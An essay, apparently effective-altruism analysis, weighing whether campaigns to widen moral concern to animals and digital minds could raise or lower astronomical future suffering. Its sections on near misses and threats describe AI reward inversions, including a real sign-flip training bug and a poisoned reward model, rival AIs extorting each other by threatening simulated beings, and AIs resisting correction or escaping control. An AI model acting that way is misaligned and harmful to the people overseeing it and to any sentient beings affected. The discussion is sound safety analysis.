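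The best evidence that values can overcome a large economic interest is Britain's outlawing of its transatlantic slave trade in 1807. Anthis and Paez cite the historian Seymour Drescher, who found that the trade was highly profitable in the years before abolition, and they conclude that a moral movement was the main cause. Baumann mentions the rival view that industrialisation made slavery obsolete, and thinks that values and technology probably influence each other. Even if Drescher is right, the same amount of public sympathy may achieve less for farmed animals because, unlike enslaved people, they cannot resist and describe what has happened to them.

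### Does concern spread from one group to another?

The link between concern for hens and concern for digital minds matters most to donors who fund animal campaigns because of s-risks. Anthis and Paez first cite history to support this link. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. The American antislavery advocate George Angell founded a similar society in Massachusetts. The philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued for the abolition of slavery, equality for women and moral consideration for animals.

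These examples show that one person can hold several kinds of concern, but not that one kind produced the others. Bentham and Mill were utilitarians, and utilitarianism would have led them to each of these causes separately. Anthis and Paez also chose people who fit the pattern, and a fair test would have to include abolitionists who cared nothing for animals. Anthis and Paez acknowledge that something else, such as growing wealth, could have widened concern for several groups at once.

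There are also historical counterexamples. Anthis and Paez point out that many Westerners are repelled by the idea of eating dogs but hardly discuss the welfare of fish. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* also mentions that some societies now care less about their dead ancestors than they once did.

The psychological studies that Anthis and Paez cite are mostly surveys. In *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*, Dhont, Hodson and Leite surveyed people in three countries about ethnic minorities and about uses of animals such as hunting, factory farming and cosmetics testing. Caviola and colleagues compared speciesism with three kinds of prejudice against humans. Both teams also measured social dominance orientation, a general preference for some groups to rank above others. The table gives the correlation between speciesism and each prejudice, before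 and after controlling for this preference. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Study | Sample | Prejudice | Correlation with speciesism | After controlling for social dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhont and colleagues | 118 Belgian students | Ethnic | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Dhont and colleagues | 198 British students and parents | Ethnic | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Dhont and colleagues | 573 White American adults | Ethnic | 0.21 | 0.04 |
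| Caviola and colleagues | 242 American adults | Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Caviola and colleagues | 242 American adults | Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Caviola and colleagues | 242 American adults | Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |

People who give animals less weight tend to be more prejudiced against other humans, but the correlation is a modest 0.32, which means that differences in one attitude account for about 10% of the differences in the other. Once the researchers control for social dominance orientation, the relationship almost disappears for prejudices other than sexism. Dhont and colleagues conclude that speciesism and ethnic prejudice both stem from the desire for some groups to dominate others.

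If attitudes to different groups share a common root, such as a taste for hierarchy, that would weaken the idea that concern for one group spreads to others. A documentary might persuade a viewer that pigs are intelligent and suffer on farms without changing the viewer's taste for hierarchy. There would then be no particular reason to expect the viewer's attitude to immigrants, or to software, to change. A campaign that made people less fond of hierarchy might improve their attitudes to many groups at once, but few animal charities set out to do that.

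However, the surveys can't rule out that concern for one group spreads to others. Caring about animals might make people less fond of hierarchy, which might make them less prejudiced. Each survey measured all the attitudes at about the same time, so the results would look the same whether concern spread this way or the attitudes had a common root.

Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers change one attitude and see whether another follows. In *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, Costello and Hodson (2010) gave people editorials comparing humans with other animals. People who read that animals are similar to humans then saw immigrants as more fully human than other readers did, and this effect appeared even among highly prejudiced readers. An editorial presenting humans as similar to animals was less effective. The two editorials make nearly the same comparison, so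 the effect seems to depend on raising the status of animals, and a small change of wording could eliminate it.

The same researchers later studied White Canadian children aged 6 to 10. According to Faunalytics' *Explaining Dehumanization Among Children*, children whose parents believed more strongly in human superiority tended to be more racist, and a video about similarities between humans and animals affected the children's attitudes to both.

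Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) described animals to children and adults as having feelings, intentions and beliefs. Both age groups came to see animals as more like humans, but remained just as willing to openly liken a human outgroup to animals. Zhou and colleagues suggest that subtle and blatant dehumanization may need different remedies, so their result does not directly contradict the Canadian one. But it shows that changing people's attitudes to animals can leave their attitudes to another group unchanged.

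*Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (2023) reports that asking people to imagine the perspective of an animal or an artificial entity had no overall effect on their moral attitudes. Imagining that perspective increased empathy, which improved attitudes, but the comparison group was told to stay objective, and that instruction seems to have improved attitudes too.

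In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), 720 people judged a chatbot or a human assistant that had acted immorally, and then thought that both the individual and its whole group deserved less moral concern. Attitudes toward one AI can therefore spread to all AIs of its kind, though in this case the effect was to reduce concern. A few badly behaved chatbots could undo some of what advocates for digital minds achieve.

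Parts of Marshall and colleagues' review of research on children are relevant to this question, but the review does not answer it. It covers judgements by children, mostly aged 5 to 10, about whether people have a duty to help or protect strangers, people far away and animals. Younger children often had a wider moral circle. In one experiment, children aged 5 to 9 tended to save two dogs rather than one person, while adults saved one person rather than 100 dogs. Among older children, those in the United States and Germany thought that only parents had to help a child in need, while those in India and Japan generally still thought that friends and strangers should help too.

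None of this measures whether concern for one group causes concern for another, but one result in the review suggests that concern for animals and concern for people can move in opposite directions. Children of about ten placed fewer animals and more people at the centre of their moral circle than children of about four did.

### Which links rest on analogy

The evidence is strongest for the link from values to decisions. Attitudes predict small personal choices, and the abolition of the slave trade suggests attitudes can sometimes change a large and profitable institution. There is also reason to think advocacy can change values. Baumann cites the rise of democracy, feminism and anti-racism, which he thinks happened at least partly because people campaigned for them.

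The evidence that concern spreads is weaker, consisting of modest correlations with a plausible common cause, a few encouraging experiments and some failures. Nearly all of it is about animals and humans. The idea that concern for hens would lead people to care about digital minds is still a guess based on analogy, and the Sentience Institute, which favours MCE, says the transfer of concern to future AIs needs more research. The claims that future decision-makers would exploit digital minds without such concern, and that concern would stop them, also rest on analogy, mainly with factory farming and slavery.

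A donor can fund work that promotes concern for digital minds directly, which avoids relying on the weakest assumption, that concern for animals will extend to digital minds. Persuading people to care about beings that may not exist yet could be harder than persuading them to care about hens. Researchers could compare the two approaches by showing one group a campaign about farmed animals and another a campaign about digital minds, then asking both some months later how much they would pay to spare a sentient program from pain.

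## Testing the ways wider moral concern could add suffering

Even if all four links in the causal chain hold, total suffering could still rise. People might create many more of the beings they have come to value. An AI built to care about those beings might get its goal slightly wrong. An enemy might also hurt them to put pressure on whoever cares about them. These dangers grow as advocacy succeeds, unlike public backlash, which makes it fail.

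### More of the beings people value

People who come to care about a kind of being may gain a strong moral reason to bring more of them into existence, if they think such beings' lives are mostly good. Vinding notes that many widely held ethical views favour larger populations of whoever is in the moral circle, provided their lives meet certain, often loose, conditions. Many classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, include animals in their circle but accept breeding them for food if their lives are good on balance. Some even think most lives on factory farms might meet that condition.

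Tomasik's two examples in the passage Vinding quotes are wildlife habitats and happy digital minds. The second could involve far more beings. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) imagine digital minds "bubbling over with happiness" and suggest that some could be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called utility monsters. These are beings who gain so much more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose that utilitarianism seems to demand the sacrifices. A society that found this persuasive would have a reason to turn as much matter and energy as it could reach into such minds.

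Wider moral concern could cause an s-risk even if no one intends any suffering. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) describes a future in which 99% of an astronomically large population is very well off and 1% suffers greatly. People who mainly want to create happiness might rank that future close to paradise, but it is also an s-risk because 1% of such a population is still an astronomical number.

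One reply is that indifference has done little to limit numbers in factory farming, where people breed huge numbers of broiler chickens for meat. If Anthis is right that powerful beings will use huge numbers of weaker minds as workers and test subjects, those minds will exist whether or not anyone cares about them, and concern would mainly affect how they live. The worry about extra beings applies fully only to beings that nobody would otherwise have a use for, such as animals on distant planets or minds created purely to be happy.

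Wider moral concern should also improve the lives that people create. Total suffering is the number of beings multiplied by their average suffering. If wider concern cut the average by 99%, total suffering would fall by 90% if the population grew to ten times its size, but would rise to ten times its original level if the population grew to 1,000 times its size. A large cut is plausible, since people who want minds to be happy would presumably design them carefully. But a factory owner stops making digital workers when one more isn't worth the energy it uses, while someone who thinks every happy mind improves the universe has no such reason to stop. So the reply is strong for futures in which people create minds to use them, and much weaker for those in which people create minds because they value the minds themselves.

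Question Mark, the forum user who doubts that MCE lowers suffering, argues that populations will be huge because natural selection will, over many generations, favour values that call for more life. People who think life is sacred tend to have more children than people who think it is wrong to have any, and some religions that encourage large families also seek converts.

Selection of this kind favours people who want more descendants. It gives them no particular reason to want more pigs or digital minds, although a general reverence for life could extend to both once people think these beings matter. If such values will come to dominate anyway, the future will be crowded, and advocates today will have little influence over how many beings exist. They might still influence how those beings live, which would be a point in favour of MCE.

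### What Vinding's calculation shows

Vinding uses a calculation from his book on effective altruism to show how much suffering an apparently strict view could permit. He compares two principles. One forbids creating even one instance of the worst forms of suffering, however much happiness comes with it. The other accepts one day of such suffering in return for ten years of the most sublime happiness. He then imagines a civilisation that colonises space and creates as many sentient beings as the accessible universe can sustain. He puts that number at more than 10³⁰ and assumes each being lives for 100 years.

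A 100-year life may contain about ten days of the worst suffering, or one day per decade. For 10³⁰ beings, that is 10³¹ days, or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ years. Vinding then requires 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of agony, which reduces the total to about 2.7 × 10¹³ years.

| Happiness required for one day of the worst suffering | Average suffering allowed per 100-year life | Total allowed for 10³⁰ beings |
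|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 days | 2.7 × 10²⁸ years |
| 10¹⁶ years | Just under a billionth of a second | 2.7 × 10¹³ years |
| No amount is enough | None | None |

The middle total is still 27 trillion years. All 8 billion people now alive would have to be in constant agony for about 3,400 years to endure that much.

So in a large enough population, a rule that sounds demanding can permit a vast amount of suffering. But these totals are upper limits, and the actual amount could be far lower. Someone who would accept a day of agony for ten years of bliss would still rather have the bliss without the agony, and a civilisation able to engineer sublime happiness might be able to prevent most agony too. Suffering would reach the limit only if the happiness unavoidably produced it in exactly the permitted proportion.

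The result also depends heavily on the size of the population. With 10²⁰ beings, still more than ten billion times the number of people alive today, the stricter rule would allow only about 2,700 years of agony in total.

Even with 10³⁰ beings, the stricter rule may not allow enough suffering for an s-risk, which must far exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Suppose a trillion sentient animals were alive at any one time over the past 100 million years and spent a millionth of their time in the worst kind of agony. (Both figures are invented.) Earth's history would then contain 10¹⁴ years of such agony, nearly four times what the stricter rule allows. The weight that future people give to suffering could therefore determine whether a population of this size is an s-risk or contains less of this agony than Earth's past.

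The calculation does not include the moral circle, so using it against MCE requires comparing the result with a future in which the circle stayed narrow. In that future, people might create only 10²⁸ digital minds, use them as workers and ignore their welfare, so that the workers spend a tenth of their lives in extreme suffering. That comes to 10²⁹ years of extreme suffering, almost four times the limit under Vinding's laxer rule, although the population is only a hundredth as large. With different invented numbers, the narrow future would contain less suffering, though Vinding thinks that unlikely.

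*The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a paper announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that even an AI that reliably followed society's present values could preserve and amplify their flaws, and might lock them in. An AI that faithfully applied Vinding's laxer rule would be one example, since it would permit enormous suffering without any technical failure. An AI that ignored digital minds because society did would be another, and in that case a wider moral circle would help.

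### Wilderness preservation

Many people who care about animals already want to protect wilderness. Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, thinks this is usually a mistake, because most wild animals that are born have more bad experiences than good ones. Many species produce tens or hundreds of offspring at a time, most of which die young and often painfully. In environmental circles, by contrast, people generally treat it as self-evident that preserving wilderness is good for animals, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Abolish Wilderness?*

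*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* replies that nature clearly contains much suffering, but that nobody has good grounds to believe strongly that it outweighs the happiness. This is very important for judging whether wilderness is good overall, but less so for s-risks, which concern suffering alone. Spreading wildlife to a million planets would multiply its suffering even if most of the animals enjoyed their lives.

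In *Does the animal rights movement encourage wilderness preservation*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik distinguishes two motives for protecting wilderness. Some advocates want individual animals to fare well and believe they do in the wild. Tomasik held this view until 2005–2006, when he learned how much suffering nature contains, so he expects others may change their minds too. Deep ecologists, who value natural processes for their own sake, worry him more because they also oppose gentler ways of relieving suffering in nature. Some animal rights views reach a similar conclusion. The philosopher Tom Regan wrote that wildlife managers should let animals be, and that their overarching goal cannot be to minimise the total suffering of wild animals.

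Some advocates love both animals and wilderness, but this does not prove that concern for animals leads people to support wilderness. Tomasik points out that both attitudes belong to a wider set of liberal values, so someone from a different background might adopt one without the other. Some of his friends began a survey on the question in 2013, but its methods had problems and they never published it. Animal Charity Evaluators later ran experiments in which people read messages about animals and then answered questions about wildlife. Tomasik finds these useful but notes that they measure immediate reactions, not attitudes that form over years.

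He thinks the animal movement is plausibly still good on balance, but the wilderness problem makes him question whether most animal charities do more good than harm. He used to regard campaigns specifically about wild-animal suffering as fairly safe, but in 2017 he added that he had become much less confident of this, because he worried that if the cause became popular, it might turn into a general call to consider wild animals' interests. Many people would understand that as a call to protect their habitats.

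Wilderness could become an s-risk only if people reproduced it on a far larger scale. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, considers whether they might do so by terraforming planets such as Mars, sending microbes to seed life elsewhere (directed panspermia), or building virtual worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* adds that some people already consider seeding the galaxy with life a moral imperative.

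The attitudes that protect wilderness on Earth could have different effects in space. Deep ecologists would probably oppose terraforming Mars as interference with the planet's natural state. Someone who cares about individual animals and thinks they are happy in the wild might support it. Tomasik suspects that terraforming will matter little, since it would probably take thousands of years and he expects digital superintelligence long before then. He worries more about simulations of nature, because people might run them indefinitely for science or for the pleasure of watching wildlife.

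The best reply is that future people will have better uses for their resources. *The resource constraints argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the share of Earth's land untouched by humans has shrunk over the past 200 years, even though many people love nature. An AI that served human wishes would have to choose between wilderness and things people want more, so wilderness would probably get a small share of the universe. The post adds that suffering in wild nature is only incidental, while a universe designed for flourishing could contain far more happiness than nature contains misery.

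That is reassuring to someone who weighs happiness against suffering. The post assumes there is no overwhelming asymmetry between the two, and it explicitly does not rule out astronomical suffering. According to DiGiovanni, the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life. If people kept one in a thousand of even a billion such planets as nature reserves, the reserves would contain a million times as much wild-animal suffering as Earth. Wilderness on a tiny share of a colonised galaxy's planets could therefore be a large s-risk, and the reply only makes it less likely that wilderness would take up much of the future.

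### Near misses

In a near miss, an AI's goal is close to what its designers intended but differs in a way that produces much suffering. An indifferent AI, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips, would cause suffering only when doing so served its goal. DiGiovanni explains that most possible goals take no account of suffering, so most failures to give an AI human values would not make it aim for more suffering. Training that almost succeeds is more dangerous in this respect because it makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions. A small error could then make the AI pursue suffering instead of avoiding it.

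Tomasik's essay on near misses, also published on Reducing Suffering, illustrates the idea with two invented cases. In the first, SignFlip, an AI is instructed to maximise V, a perfect description of human values. An error adds a minus sign, so the AI maximises −V and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. Tomasik hopes this toy example is unrealistic.

In the second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask the AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is, so it creates minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AI would not be aiming for it. This AI might even be better than an indifferent one in some respects. It might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, while an indifferent AI would simulate tortured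 minds if the results were useful.

Human concern for animals already causes harm in this way. Some Buddhists traditionally free animals that are about to die. Tomasik quotes experts who say this practice became a business in which trappers catch animals for people to buy and release, then often catch them again. This trade would not exist if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes. He worries that this could change with a powerful AI, because the harm from an error could far exceed the good that concern would otherwise do.

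The best-known machine example comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019). The researchers trained a language model with a reward based on human judgements and a penalty that kept its text close to natural language. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while learning to produce the outputs that people rated worst. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

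The model did so badly because the rest of its training had taught it what people disliked and how to write it fluently. It was a small research system that harmed nobody, and the team could fix the code and start again. Designers might not be able to do that with a powerful AI that protected its goal from correction.

More recent work shows other ways a trained system's preferences can end up reversed. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write that reversed labels, which mark the worse of two answers as the preferred one, are ubiquitous in human feedback. They propose a training method that estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. Occasional reversed labels would normally weaken what a system learns without reversing it.

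A complete reversal is also possible. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers further trained a reward model, a system that scores another model's answers during training, on 1,000 harmful examples from one subject area. Its preferences inverted in that area and in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model from which the reward model was built.

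So a reversal can happen without a sign error, and it can spread well beyond the data that caused it. However, the researchers supplied harmful data on purpose, and a reward model that prefers the worse answer in so many areas would fail a basic check. You can't infer from the experiment how often developers would miss such a failure in a system powerful enough to cause an s-risk.

The strongest defence of MCE here is that disastrous near misses may be extremely unlikely. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum question prompted by the 2019 error, begins with its author's earlier view that such scenarios are a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dictates what a person does. Gloor thinks the vast majority of flawed attempts to give an AI human values would lead to no more suffering than a typical AI with unrelated goals, though a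 few could turn out exceptionally badly.

Developers can also guard against these errors. Tomasik mentions memory that corrects stray changes, sanity checks, and teams that specify the AI's goal independently. Gloor favours AI systems that let people correct them, which would give developers more time to find mistakes. He also advises against trying to specify human values fully in early designs. These measures would work well against a reversed sign, which is easy to recognise once someone looks, but less well against MisconfiguredMinds, because developers who misunderstood digital happiness might inspect the AI's goal and approve it.

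### How moral circle expansion could make a near miss worse

The more kinds of beings an AI's goal covers, the more kinds a mistake in that goal can harm, and some of them may take fewer resources to create than humans. Tomasik compares a cow, with about 3 billion neurons, to a human, with about 85 billion. If the computing power needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, which he admits is a crude assumption, an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a quarter as much as a human's would then consider a MisconfiguredMinds future full of cows seven times as bad as one full of humans.

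Concern for digital minds could increase the harm even more. A mistaken AI might create vastly more minds if people valued digital minds as well as biological beings, because it would no longer be limited to the number it could support in living bodies. In SignFlip, the AI would torment whatever its designers cared about, so persuading them to care about insects would make it more likely to torment insects.

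Tomasik roughly calculates how unlikely SignFlip must be for concern about suffering to remain worthwhile. He assumes that without SignFlip the future will contain a millionth of the greatest amount of suffering the universe could contain. Spreading concern could then prevent at most a millionth of that maximum, while SignFlip would produce all of it. If the AI could make this error only because people had opposed suffering, a chance of SignFlip above one in a million would make their opposition harmful in expectation.

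Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and draws no overall conclusion from it. The one-in-a-million figure for suffering is only an illustration, and the threshold scales with it. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of M, concern would remain worthwhile up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of SignFlip. But real advocacy would prevent only part of the suffering. If it prevented 1%, both thresholds would be a hundred times lower.

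The calculation also needs adjusting before it applies to MCE, because people already care about human suffering. A reversed AI would therefore torment human-like minds even if nobody had campaigned for animals. MCE is responsible only for the extra harm the AI could do by choosing victims that require fewer resources. In the example of the cows, that would be six-sevenths of the total, which hardly changes the threshold. If tormenting human-like digital minds required no more resources than tormenting any others, MCE would add almost nothing. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because it depends on what kinds of computation can suffer and how intensely.

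A narrow moral circle can also produce a near miss. Gloor worries that people will too early lock into an AI's goals a definition of suffering that leaves out, for example, digital minds that resemble insects. Because humans value creating sentient life, an AI with human values might then fill the future with simulated wildlife or characters in virtual reality games and ignore their suffering. Wider concern among the designers is the obvious remedy in this case.

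These dangers are easier to compare than the one-in-a-million calculation suggests. An AI could overlook digital minds without any bug, just by copying attitudes that are common today, while SignFlip requires a specific error that escapes every check. Wider concern therefore seems likely to prevent the more probable kind of near miss but make the less probable kinds worse. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse, and SignFlip is so extreme that even a very small probability of it could outweigh the benefit.

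Advocates also have some choice about how concern enters an AI. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is quite beneficial among people who can research these questions, and that wider public concern helps produce such people. He is less sure that anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AI's goals. Teaching AI developers to notice possible digital suffering could therefore carry less near-miss risk than pressing them to include every sentient being in the objective their AI maximises.

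### Threats against beings someone cares about

A kidnapper can extort money only from people who care about the hostage, and powerful AI systems could be extorted in the same way. Gloor imagines an AI that developers have successfully given human values, but that has to compete with AIs that don't share them. A rival could threaten to do something terrible by human standards to make the AI surrender its resources. DiGiovanni points out that AIs might cause harm purely as a tactic, so the rival would not need to enjoy cruelty.

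Suppose one AI cares about pigs and controls a star system that a rival AI wants. The rival threatens to simulate a billion pigs in agony unless it gets the system. If the first AI gives in, no pigs suffer, but the rival learns that threats work. If the first AI refuses, the rival must either back down or carry out the threat to show that it was serious. Neither AI wants the threat carried out, but this could still happen if each misjudged how far the other would go, much as governments can end up in wars that leave both sides worse off.

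If the first AI had not cared about pigs, the rival would have had no reason to threaten them. But the rival could have threatened simulated humans instead, so an AI with ordinary human values is already open to extortion. As with near misses, MCE makes extortion worse to the extent that it adds victims whom a rival can hurt using fewer resources.

The effect also depends on whose moral circle expands. A rival that cared about pigs would be reluctant to torture them, so this threat would be less likely if both sides came to care about pigs. If only one side did, the other would gain an advantage. Advocates may be able to influence the developers of some AI systems, but the rivals Gloor has in mind are AIs that have escaped human control, which advocates have no obvious way to influence.

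Bargaining research might make such threats less harmful. DiGiovanni describes a proposal to give an AI a surrogate goal. For instance, designers could train it to object to the manufacture of giant purple cubes as strongly as it objects to the suffering of pigs. A rival could then threaten to make cubes and expect the same response as if it had threatened pigs. If the negotiation failed, the rival would make cubes instead of causing suffering. Surrogate goals are one form of safe Pareto improvement, a way of delegating decisions to AI systems that leads to an outcome every party prefers to what would have happened otherwise.

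A surrogate goal would protect the original members of the moral circle as well as the new ones, so it could remove most of the extra risk from MCE if it worked. For it to work, designers would have to adopt it before conflicts began, the AI would have to keep it when modifying itself, and rivals would have to believe that the AI really cared about the cubes. DiGiovanni describes bargaining methods as an area of research that gets little attention compared with AI alignment. Even AIs that want to avoid conflict may fail to reach an agreement if they have different ideas of what is fair.

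Surrogate goals would also do little against spite, the danger Baumann raised in 2021. A rival that wanted only concessions would have no reason to target pigs rather than cubes, but one that wanted revenge might choose pigs because they can suffer.

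## Testing whether values spread today would reach those who decide

The benefits and dangers described so far both depend on today's values still influencing decisions when the amount of suffering at stake becomes astronomical. If they don't, moral circle expansion (MCE) does little good or harm. Doubts about this influence therefore count mainly against the size and priority claims.

### How often AI designers' attitudes would matter

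Lewis's low ranking of MCE rests on his doubt that AI designers' moral circles would often decide whether AI leads to vast suffering.

AI designers may not need a wide moral circle, because those who care only about humans might still build a system that learns values well and does not repeat their moral mistakes. A wide circle may also not be enough, because designers who care about every sentient being might still be selfish, reflect too little, hold naive views about how many beings should exist, be in an arms race or make a technical error. Lewis thinks that ranking MCE alongside AI safety research requires a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", which holds that only people without moral faults could create an AI without serious moral faults.

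MCE can be valuable even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome, as seat belts are valuable in a crash without being either. Its value by this route depends on how often the designers' moral circle would decide the outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that developers can control a powerful AI's goals, and a 25% chance that, if they can, they simply copy their present attitudes into it. Their moral circle would then decide the outcome in 10% of futures. If better alignment research raised the first figure to 80%, that share would rise to 20%. So a donor who is pessimistic about alignment should also expect less from MCE by this route.

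Anthis replied that Lewis's considerations "make sense" and that he had little to add to his post. In the post, he had partly answered them by arguing that MCE also matters in futures where AI develops slowly or never becomes dominant. In those futures, the treatment of sentient beings would depend on ordinary politics and culture, so Lewis's argument about AI designers would not apply.

They disagreed more about which campaigns to run. Lewis noted that work on global poverty and climate change also widens moral circles, and that campaigns for pets might be a good way to foster concern for animals, even though they are a poor way to help animals now. Anthis preferred campaigns for farmed animals because they are more neglected, and because factory farms resemble the futures he fears, in which most of society ignores vast numbers of sentient beings. He was less worried about futures full of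 suffering digital companions that resemble cats and dogs.

Anthis regarded advocacy for digital minds as one of the better alternatives. He and his colleagues considered making it the Sentience Institute's focus, but decided against it largely because they expected a new charity for digital minds to struggle for support. He gave this reason in 2018, before chatbots became widely used, so it may no longer hold. He also doubted that advocates could move AI researchers' views far from those of the people around them. If he was right, public attitudes matter even if only developers end up making the decisions.

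### Would careful reflection widen the circle anyway?

Under AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a powerful AI would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had much longer to think, rather than copy anyone's present attitudes. CEV is the best-known proposal of this kind. If such a process reliably led people to care about all sentient beings, advocacy today would add almost nothing to its result.

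Tomasik published his case for spreading values in April 2013, according to the reading list in *Moral advocacy*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two months later, Christiano (2013) wrote in *Against moral advocacy* that changing society's long-term values is probably not a reasonable goal for altruists. He thought it might be impossible, but he objected mainly that success "would not be particularly desirable".

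One of Christiano's reasons, according to Anthis, is that he expects people's values to converge, because "the space of all human values is not very broad", and is optimistic about where reflection will lead. If so, advocates are at best hurrying people towards views they would reach anyway. Anthis points out that this argument does not specifically address concern for all sentient beings, which may be a less likely result than values that help people cooperate. Humans have practical reasons to respect other humans, who can return favours and retaliate, but those reasons don't extend to a simple program that runs a mine, because it can do neither.

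One commenter on Anthis's post thought MCE would matter only under an odd combination of conditions. The AI's creators would have to be open to persuasion, wish not to be persuaded, and build an AI that followed that wish. Some religious believers may want to keep their faith even if an argument could change their minds, but few people feel that way about a small moral circle. Anthis answered that the creators might just be satisfied with their present views and never give the AI values that would lead to a wider circle, even if they didn't oppose one.

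In another comment, Gloor questioned whether neutral reflection is possible. Whoever designs a reflection process must decide, for example, which arguments people will hear and how much their goals may change. A process that leads everyone to a very wide moral circle might reach conclusions that most people now find absurd, while one that protects their present goals might never produce such a wide circle. A commenter had suggested treating failure to reach a wide circle as a serious bug in the process. Gloor thought fine-tuning the process this way was worthwhile, but said it would involve trade-offs between properties people want.

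Tomasik cited his disagreement with Yudkowsky as evidence against convergence. The two seem to share the same metaphysics of consciousness, and both have thought about the subject in depth, but they hold almost opposite views on how many kinds of beings matter morally. Tomasik concludes that people's starting points greatly affect the views they end up with. Two people are a tiny sample, but they agree on so much else that we would expect them to agree more on this question if views tended to converge.

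Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will aim at what is good, makes a fuller case. People with different values now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because these help with almost any goal. That agreement may break down once technology makes them abundant and people can pursue their ultimate aims. The essay compares reflection to two people walking from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be near each other, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Advanced AI might let each person run billions of simulated reflections. People who started with different views could still reach different conclusions, even if none of them made a factual or logical mistake.

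The comparison also raises a problem for advocates, because a campaign that moved everyone's starting point by ten metres would hardly matter after 100 miles. Changing their direction could matter a great deal, which suggests that teaching people to ask which beings can suffer may have a more lasting effect than persuading them to avoid a particular product.

Forethought gives another reason to doubt that the moral circle will widen by itself. Much past progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. So the process that brought excluded humans into the moral circle might not work for the beings most at risk.

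Another commenter expected technology to make trade easier between people with different values. Even if people's values never converged, a minority who cared about digital minds could then buy protection for those minds cheaply, and it might matter little whether 10% or 100% of people had a wide moral circle. Tomasik replied that the difference could still be substantial, depending on how much the protection cost and how strongly the minority felt. He added that, for stranger kinds of beings, the relevant difference might be between 1% and 10% of people caring about them.

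Forethought also considers partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a very good future, but only under the right conditions. If trade works well, an advocate gains far more from the first few per cent of supporters than from the last few. This gives advocates a reason to seek a small minority committed to neglected beings before trying to win over whole societies.

### Rival campaigns, backlash and drift

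Christiano's other objection is that rival advocates may cancel out each other's efforts, which would make spreading values a zero-sum game. A commenter on Anthis's post observed that Christians, libertarians and nationalists could all cite an approaching value lock-in as a reason to promote their own values now. By contrast, almost everyone benefits from preventing human extinction.

Baumann replies that widening the moral circle harms hardly anyone, so few people have a strong reason to fight it. He adds that even competing values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare. He also says advocacy contributes arguments that help people reflect, which is good by most value systems. He thinks ordinary politics handles the remaining conflict tolerably well, as groups promote their own priorities and then compromise in parliament.

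The claim that MCE harms hardly anyone is the weakest of these answers. Better conditions for hens can make eggs more expensive, and protecting digital minds could deprive firms of their cheapest workers. Anthis says he never hears anyone defend a small moral circle for its own sake, but he expects more opposition to including insects, and still more to including simple computer programs. Insects and simple programs are among the beings a future society seems most likely to neglect, so the zero-sum objection becomes stronger as advocacy moves from popular animals to the beings that matter most for s-risks.

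Baumann quotes Max Daniel's related point that many religious, political and philosophical groups already compete to spread their values. Baumann thinks the number of groups matters less than how many appeal to the same people. He thinks the main obstacle is that relatively few people are strongly altruistic and think much about philosophy. But he concedes that people often keep the values they encounter first, which gives an advantage to whichever group reaches them earliest.

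Opposition can also arise without a rival campaign. Baumann's example is the Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaigning against LGBT people may have created more LGBT activists. Animal advocates could provoke a similar reaction, perhaps by making people feel threatened. The American study linked feeling threatened by vegetarianism with later excluding animals from moral concern. Anthis considers confrontational tactics the main way MCE could backfire. Baumann warns against counting this problem twice, once as backlash and again as part of the zero-sum objection.

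Backlash is one way values might drift back to an equilibrium, as an ecosystem can recover after a disturbance. Baumann accepts that most positions people campaigned for in the past are now irrelevant. But he sees no reason to assume that a campaign's effect always shrinks, because the people it persuades may persuade others.

Drift matters more the later values lock in. Suppose a campaign persuades an extra 10% of the population, and half of the remaining gain disappears every 25 years. About 7.6 percentage points of the gain would be left if lock-in came ten years after the campaign, but only about 0.01 points if it came after 250 years.

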